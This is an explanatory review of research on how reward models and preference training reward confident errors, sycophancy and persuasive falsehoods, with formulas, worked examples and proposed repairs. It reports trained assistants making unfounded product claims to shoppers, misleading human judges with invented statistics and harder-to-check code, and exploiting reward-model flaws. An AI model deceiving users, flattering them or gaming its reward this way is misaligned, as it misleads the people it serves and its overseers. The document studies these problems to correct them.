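|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 64.1% → 58.3% | 48.6% → 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 99.5% → 62.7% | 95.4% → 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 99.8% → 69.6% | 98.7% → 49.7% |
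| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 95.8% → 75.1% | 82.3% → 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |

The last two columns show that, after the repair, all five models tended to score the plain version higher when they could identify the right answer and the hedged version higher when they couldn't. The blanket penalty seems to have hidden this useful distinction. The result was weaker in maths, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored the plain version higher on 60.8% of the questions it got wrong.

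The repair left average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat, unchanged at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues also examined 257 pairs of RewardBench2 responses in which the repair changed the winner. On a ten-point scale of expressed uncertainty, GPT-5.1 gave the new winners an average of 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The repair therefore has a modest effect outside short quiz answers.

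Removing too much can make a reward model worse. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher labels on the questions it could answer. Projecting out the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the projection left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. That model's scores for the labels already contained good information about correctness, and the full projection removed much of it.

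### Why the same repair fails for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues used the same method to test whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They added "I think the answer is X" to the question and kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

The researchers then found the direction that separates agreement from disagreement and projected it out. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, this cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But correct suggestions also fixed fewer of the answers the model had got wrong by itself, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI's model got worse on both measures in maths. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the share of its wrong answers that correct suggestions fixed fell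 from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Harmful agreement is hard to isolate because agreement is good or bad depending on whether the user is right. "Yes, in 1950" and "Yes, in 1957" are both agreement, and the reward models' activations barely distinguished the helpful kind from the harmful kind. A simple classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.81 and 1.00 at separating hedged answers from plain ones, and fell close to chance once the researchers removed a single direction from the activations. Hedging is much easier to isolate because it uses recognisable wording. Correcting a reward model's penalty for doubt would therefore not stop it from rewarding flattery.

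### Teaching a reward model when confidence is deserved

Leng and colleagues proposed two other repairs, which change the training instead of the activations. Both use stated confidence scores. In calibrated reward modelling, they take pairs of chosen and rejected responses and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each. The reward model then gets extra training to minimise the average of

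$$-\log\sigma\big(R(c,\text{high})-R(c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(r,\text{low})-R(r,\text{high})\big),$$

where $R$ is the score, $c$ the chosen response and $r$ the rejected one. The first term shrinks when confidence raises the score of a chosen response, and the second when confidence lowers the score of a rejected one.

Calibrated reward calculation leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant trains. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from a response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent ones:

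$$\text{reward} = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Claiming high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average. If that average is 2, a response that scores 3 gets 3.8 when the assistant claims 90% confidence and 2.2 when it claims 10%. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% and 1.8 at 10%.

Both methods reduced calibration error. When Llama 3 8B answered common-sense questions directly, expected calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary preference training, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted calculation. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%, and scores on a benchmark of open-ended conversation barely changed. But the assistant's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.58 after ordinary training and 0.56 and 0.58 with the two methods. On this question set, the assistant had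 mostly learned to claim less confidence whether it was right or wrong. In maths with step-by-step reasoning, separation improved slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55 and 0.56.

A more basic limit is that neither formula has a term for truth, and neither does the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters liked "1957", both repairs would teach the assistant to be confident about it. Where trainers have an answer key, they can avoid this problem by rewarding correctness directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that rewarding correctness alone does not push stated confidence up or down. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds a penalty for wrong answers so that "I don't know" can be the best reply.

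### Does the penalty reach the assistant?

Several comparisons of models before and after preference training suggest that these scoring models do penalise doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that, in the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example responses used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a version trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Leng and colleagues found that assistants' stated confidence was more spread out before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

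Calibration sometimes improved even as confidence rose. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered the expected calibration error in nine of their twelve comparisons. In maths with step-by-step reasoning, for example, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen from about 98% to almost 100%.

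The most direct contrary result comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*, whose authors include Fein and Lamparth. They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that penalised hedged wrong answers most consistently in the earlier tests. Stated confidence stayed at about 0.80 and accuracy on trivia questions didn't change, so the reward model's strong bias produced no measurable overconfidence. One possible reason is that the bias only matters when the assistant's candidate replies differ in how much they hedge, which may be rare for ordinary prompts. The experiment also covered only one small model and one training recipe, and it measured stated confidence rather than hedges in prose.

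Stated confidence did rise, to 0.84, when the researchers added a penalty for long responses. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but trivia accuracy also dropped, from 0.56 to 0.41, and the assistant's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Correcting one bias had worsened another. The same paper proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a repair that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. This limit applies to the projection of the hedging direction, because Fein and colleagues never trained an assistant on the repaired scores. The repair did little harm to rankings, since RewardBench2 accuracy was unchanged, but an assistant might still find another way to exploit the scores.

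Another limit is that the answers were short. The hedge makes up most of a reply like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". One sentence of doubt in a page of medical advice would have less weight, and a reward model might even treat it as a sign of care. The questions also had known answers, unlike many of the requests people make of assistants.

Commercial reward models may behave differently again, and companies rarely let outsiders test them. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had access to the one used to train Claude 2, but they tested it for sycophancy, not for whether it penalised doubt. They gave it 266 popular misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake. It scored these replies above brief corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the false replies, but on the hardest misconceptions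 the false replies still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used another of Anthropic's reward models to pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts.

The Claude 2 model's scores also depended on the rest of the conversation. Its choices became less sycophantic when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start. A request such as "tell me if you're unsure" might likewise shrink a reward model's penalty for hedging. Anyone with access to the scores could test this by comparing them for the same pairs of answers with and without the request.

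## How does training turn a slight preference into a habit?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into an assistant's usual behaviour. If raters choose confident errors over abstentions in 60% of comparisons, the trained assistant may give confident errors more than 60% of the time, and with strong enough training it may hardly ever abstain. Shapira and colleagues worked out, for an idealised form of training, when a behaviour becomes more common and by how much.

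### The amplification formula

Shapira and colleagues start from the usual training objective, including its penalty for drifting from the original assistant. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the reply probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ holds the probabilities before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. The best possible solution is

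$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Training thus multiplies each reply's original probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's score. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight of the original assistant's replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one reply scores a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 5$. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the scores.

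The paper's first theorem follows from this. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of a reply, for instance 1 if the reply shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big).$$

The behaviour grows exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the replies the original assistant would give, those that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem only to agreement with users' false beliefs. They prove it for any bounded $g$, so it also holds for confident errors, but that application extends their work and they have not tested it.

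When each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the formula becomes simpler. If $p$ is the original share of replies that show it, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the replies that show the behaviour and $m_0$ that of the replies that don't. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the original assistant always or never behaves this way, because training then has nothing to choose between.

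### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. On questions it cannot answer, an assistant at first gives a confident error 40% of the time and abstains the other 60%. Raters who compare the two responses choose the confident error 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, in favor of the confident error.

If an abstention scores 0, its weight is 1 and the weight of a confident error is $1.5^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the average weight $Z$ is $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.2$. The share of confident errors therefore rises by $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.1$, from 40% to 50%. The table shows the results for other values of $\beta$, and for a case in which raters choose the error only 40% of the time.

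| Strength of optimisation (β) | Confident errors if raters choose them 60% of the time | Confident errors if raters choose them 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 84% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% |

Here the raters' preferences determine the direction of the change and $\beta$ determines its size. Stronger optimisation is harmful if raters slightly prefer confident errors and helpful if they slightly prefer abstentions.

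### How many errors must raters spot?

Raters' preferences depend on whether they notice the errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a confident error beats an abstention 70% of the time when the rater misses it and 10% of the time when the rater spots it. If raters spot a share $s$ of the errors, confident errors win

$$0.7(1-s) + 0.1s = 0.7 - 0.6s$$

of all comparisons. This is more than half when $s$ is below one third, so confident errors gain whenever raters spot fewer than one in three.

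This threshold assumes that the reward model gives every confident error the same score. But some errors are easier to spot than others, and a reward model may learn to score them differently. Suppose raters always spot half of the assistant's confident errors and never spot the other half. Errors then win 40% of comparisons overall. If the reward model gave them all the same score, their share of replies would fall from 40% to 31% at $\beta = 1$, as in the table.

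When the reward model scores the two kinds of error separately, errors that raters miss score $\ln(7/3)$ higher than abstentions, and errors that raters spot score $\ln 9$ lower. At $\beta = 1$, the spotted errors fall from 20% of replies to 2%, but the missed errors rise from 20% to 43%, so total errors rise from 40% to 45%. In this example, a more discerning reward model makes the problem worse because training can then select the errors that raters miss.

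### When rare replies decide the outcome

Because the weights are exponential, a few replies with very high scores can also outweigh many ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues show that this can reverse the direction of the change as $\beta$ grows. In an adapted version of their counterexample, every confident error scores 1. Nineteen out of 20 abstentions are a curt "I don't know" and score 0, but the twentieth also explains where to find the answer and scores 3. Confident errors have the higher average score, 1 against 0.15. Starting from 40%, their share rises to 48% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 19% at $\beta = 2$, because the helpful abstentions now have most of the weight. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

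The share of comparisons won can also mislead. Suppose confident errors beat abstentions 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is about 0.09 points lower than that of abstentions, because a near-certain loss implies a very large score gap. An auditor needs the whole spread of scores as well as the win rate to predict the effect of training.

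Real training also differs from the formula. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model that has learned from unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that finds the exact solution. Companies have limited data and computing power, and an assistant may learn to produce replies that exploit flaws in the reward model. The figures in the worked example should therefore be read as illustrations rather than forecasts.

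### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored all 128 with open reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

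To see whether these gaps predicted behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection. An assistant writes $N$ replies to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This applies the pressure of a reward model without any retraining. Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem:

$$\text{change in the average of } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

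where $U$ is the share of the original assistant's replies that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking counts, so a tiny lead can matter as much as a large one. If every confident error in the worked example scored just above every abstention, a best-of-four assistant would abstain only when all four drafts did. That has a probability of $0.6^4$, or 13%, so it would give confident errors 87% of the time.

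As $N$ grew, the assistant agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and less often on the other prompts, as predicted. Shapira and colleagues also found that an assistant agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues used different hidden instructions to produce the two sets of replies. One was to support the user and not acknowledge that the user could be wrong, and the other was to put accuracy first. The agreeing replies may therefore also have sounded more assertive, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect reward models' known bias toward assertiveness or less hedging. The experiment also had no abstentions, so it doesn't show how often a confident error outscores "I don't know".

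They conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may share the misconception. Thumbs-up ratings and public votes work this way. Nobody has yet used their framework to compare these raters with people who didn't write the prompt.

### When the assistant doesn't know

An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is similar to the worked example. A small assistant, Llama 3 8B, advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's product data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. In the last case, the honest reply was that the assistant didn't know.

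The assistant gave that honest reply 62.3% of the time before preference training and 9.7% of the time afterwards. Unfounded claims, either that the product had the feature or that it lacked it, rose from 37.7% to 90.3% of replies. In the idealised formula, a 60% preference for such claims would produce a change of this size at a $\beta$ of about 7.

But the assistant became more definite in only one direction. Claims that the feature was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, while claims that it was absent fell from 16.8% to 5.8%. A reward for confidence alone should have increased both, so the training seems to have favoured good news, which is closer to telling customers what they want to hear. When the data listed the feature as absent, the assistant claimed it was present in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. Liang and colleagues found that the model's internal estimates of the truth had changed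 less than its claims, which mostly no longer reflected them.

The assistants in this experiment came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The preferences used to train them came from a larger Llama model, which played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. As a remedy, *RLHS* also tried a second version of the training, in which the simulated customer saw the likely outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before giving its preference.

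Two hundred people then tried the two resulting assistants. Straight after the conversation, they rated the ordinary version 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the ordinary version and 23% for the hindsight version. The misleading assistant's false claims had won over the simulated customer, but real people rated it barely higher even before they knew the outcome. Showing raters what happened next is one way to raise the share of errors they spot above the threshold.

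### Errors that become harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program.

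For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated human checkers, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and ten experienced student programmers to judge the code. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

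| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

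The judges approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same problems. The judges used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the higher approval was not just a result of laziness.

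Trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, the model made up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models' programs were harder to read and could pass all of a judge's tests while being wrong. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. But neither kind of training rewarded models for admitting ignorance, and the question-answering task required them to pick an answer. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive errors become, but it can't show whether models would choose confident errors over abstaining.

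A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. It found that the experiment's code cut the passages very short. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Because the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training was left mainly to reward persuasive arguments.

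Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result, that reward rose during training while accuracy fell. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

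The re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups in full. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model without that flaw. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers were harder to catch. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts in the time they have.

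The two results are compatible. When the assistant can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, giving correct answers is an effective way to score well. When neither is possible, training can still improve the assistant's argument for its answer. Wen and colleagues' question task is therefore poor evidence about preference training in general, but useful evidence about questions an assistant cannot answer, where confident errors do the most damage.

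### Penalising the behaviour directly

If the reward favours an unwanted behaviour, trainers can subtract a penalty. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from growing. The corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $A$ is 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Among all the assistants that agree no more often than the original did, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In the worked example, the equivalent penalty on confident errors is $\ln 1.5$, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The share of confident errors then stays at 40% for any $\beta$. Reducing it below its starting point would take a larger penalty.

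Shapira and colleagues derived this correction without testing it, but a similar penalty has worked in an experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N selection, with $N$ up to 32, to choose an assistant's comments on poems. With the ordinary reward, a larger $N$ made the comments depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, whereas with the penalty a larger $N$ made them depend less on that claim.

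Any such penalty works only as well as its detector. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a reply can endorse a belief by omission. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may exploit them, as it can exploit a reward model. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle.

A detector for confident errors has to recognise both unhedged wording, which is fairly easy, and falsehood, which is much harder. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage its code, but on their own trained model it was barely better than chance. Penalising all unhedged answers would avoid the need to detect falsehood, but it would also punish correct ones such as "1950". Trainers could instead apply the penalty only to questions they know the assistant cannot answer, as Shapira and colleagues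 do with prompts that contain a false belief. The assistant would then have to learn to abstain on other questions it can't answer while still answering those it can.

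## Do accuracy tests also reward guessing, and what scoring would stop it?

Yes, most tests of AI models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess may earn a point but "I don't know" never can. Developers who train models to do well on such tests could end up with models that make confident errors, even if people didn't prefer confident answers. OpenAI's Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors make this argument in the research paper behind *Why language models hallucinate*. They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how many it would lose.

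### Where the errors start

Kalai and colleagues first explain why models make errors even before anyone rates or grades their answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but birthdays don't follow a pattern. A model that has never read a person's birthday can still state one, but it will probably be wrong.

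Their proof links writing to judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above some cut-off. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum depends on the share that appear only once in the training text, because that share is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

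This minimum holds for models whose probabilities match the text they learned from. But a program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to all others would never make an error. The question is then why later training doesn't teach models to abstain more often.

### Why a guess beats a blank

If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. A random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point, and a random guess among four options is worth a quarter. Abstaining earns zero, so it is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

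Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the test sets that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing false statements.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

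| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above the other model, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting only a twentieth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that accuracy tests made o4-mini guess.

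### What penalty would make abstaining worthwhile?

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer that has probability $p$ of being right is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. At $t = 0.5$, a mistake costs 1 point and the same guess is worth 0.2. Setting $t = 0$ brings back ordinary grading.

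Earlier versions of the American SAT and several other national exams also deducted marks for wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have used such penalties before. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better than a bold one only when the penalty is large. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every setting by changing how readily it answers. They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a few separate hallucination tests won't do much to discourage guessing if it raises a model's scores on hundreds of ordinary tests.

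The proposal has gaps, some of which the paper acknowledges. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one false date among 50 true statements would count as wrong. It also has no category for a hedged answer or a partial one such as "sometime in autumn". People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model might learn to abstain when the prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

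### Overconfidence without human raters

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained with a reward based only on whether its answers are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model earned 1 if its answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise, with no human rater or reward model involved.

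The researchers then asked the model for a confidence figure with each answer, on HotpotQA and six question sets it hadn't trained on. The last row of the table shows the results for a second version of the training, which also rewarded honest confidence figures.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
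| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article about the work, Puri says that ordinary training of this kind "actively hurts" calibration. Calibration did worsen on the new tasks. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell, but only because the model got more answers right. After correctness training, the error equals the share of wrong answers on both HotpotQA and the new tasks (37% and 46%), as it would if the model claimed about 100% confidence every time. Before training, the same calculation gives an average stated confidence of about 93%. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

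The reward can't have favoured those claims directly, because the model had to state its confidence only after training. Grading for correctness directly encourages a model to answer instead of abstaining. It is less clear why its stated confidence also rises, but this may be a side effect of learning to settle on one answer.

### Paying for honest confidence

In the second version, which Damani and colleagues call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence $q$ with every answer during training. The reward subtracts a Brier score from the point for correctness:

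$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first grows with $p$. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state that likelihood accurately. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but 0.20 if it states 100%. Deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence is a perfect forecast, but it scores 0, so the model gains nothing from it.

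RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and cut calibration error by more than 90%. On new tasks, it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which was still large. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the error was 0.26 after correctness training and 0.10 after RLCR.

The balance between the two terms matters because if the Brier score counted double, an honest answer would earn $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model would then score higher by giving up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested this with a smaller Qwen model and a version of HotpotQA with missing sources. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on the hardest. Adding the Brier score with double weight cut these to 53% and 10%, while single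 weight, as in RLCR, gave 63% and 20%. Some models trained with flawed rewards began to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Double weight also reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but made hardly any difference on another.

The paper also connects these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random, and a model that states confidence $q$ answers whenever $t$ is below $q$. If the probability of drawing each threshold is proportional to $1-t$, so that low thresholds are more common, the model's average score is exactly the RLCR reward. If all thresholds are equally common, the reward is harsher, and a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points instead of about 1. In theory, the harsher reward makes a model err towards underconfidence, while RLCR treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

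The training results mostly supported this. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and the harsher rewards produced less overconfidence. But the harshest reward also reduced accuracy on the more fragile maths set, where it was 33% on easy problems, compared with 53% for correctness alone. In theory a model gains nothing by answering wrongly under that reward, so training can go badly even when the incentives are right.

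### Training for a listener

RLCR produces percentages, which assistants seldom give in conversation. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) instead trained models on how confident their wording sounds to someone who doesn't know the answer. A speaker model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each reply. The researchers deleted the answer from the replies, so the listener had to judge by tone and detail.

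They then ranked the replies using both the listener's decision and the answer key. The best outcomes were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it rejected. Rejecting a right answer came next, and accepting a wrong one came last. They trained the speaker on pairs of better and worse replies using preference optimisation. This is the same technique as in ordinary preference training, but the preferences also depend on whether the answer is correct.

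People also accepted fewer wrong answers after this training. Five people judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after it, and the researchers left out questions whose answers the judges knew. Before training, the judges accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones out of 79. Afterwards, they accepted 30 right and 17 wrong out of 78. The sample is small, but the drop in wrong answers accepted was statistically significant.

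In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) try to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence, which they estimate by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent the answers are. The model gives a confidence figure for each sentence of its reply and then predicts what share of those figures match its internal confidence. When a reply's figures match better than average, training reinforces it up to twice as strongly, depending on how accurate the prediction was. The total reward also includes correctness. Another model then turns the figures into hedges that suit the reader.

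This feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning without reducing accuracy. But a model can report its internal confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If it wrongly answers "1957" every time, it is perfectly consistent, so a faithful report of its confidence would be a confident error. Only the parts of the reward that depend on whether the answer is correct can discourage such errors.

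### How often do leading models guess?

One prominent test already penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), written for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalty at $t = 0.5$. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

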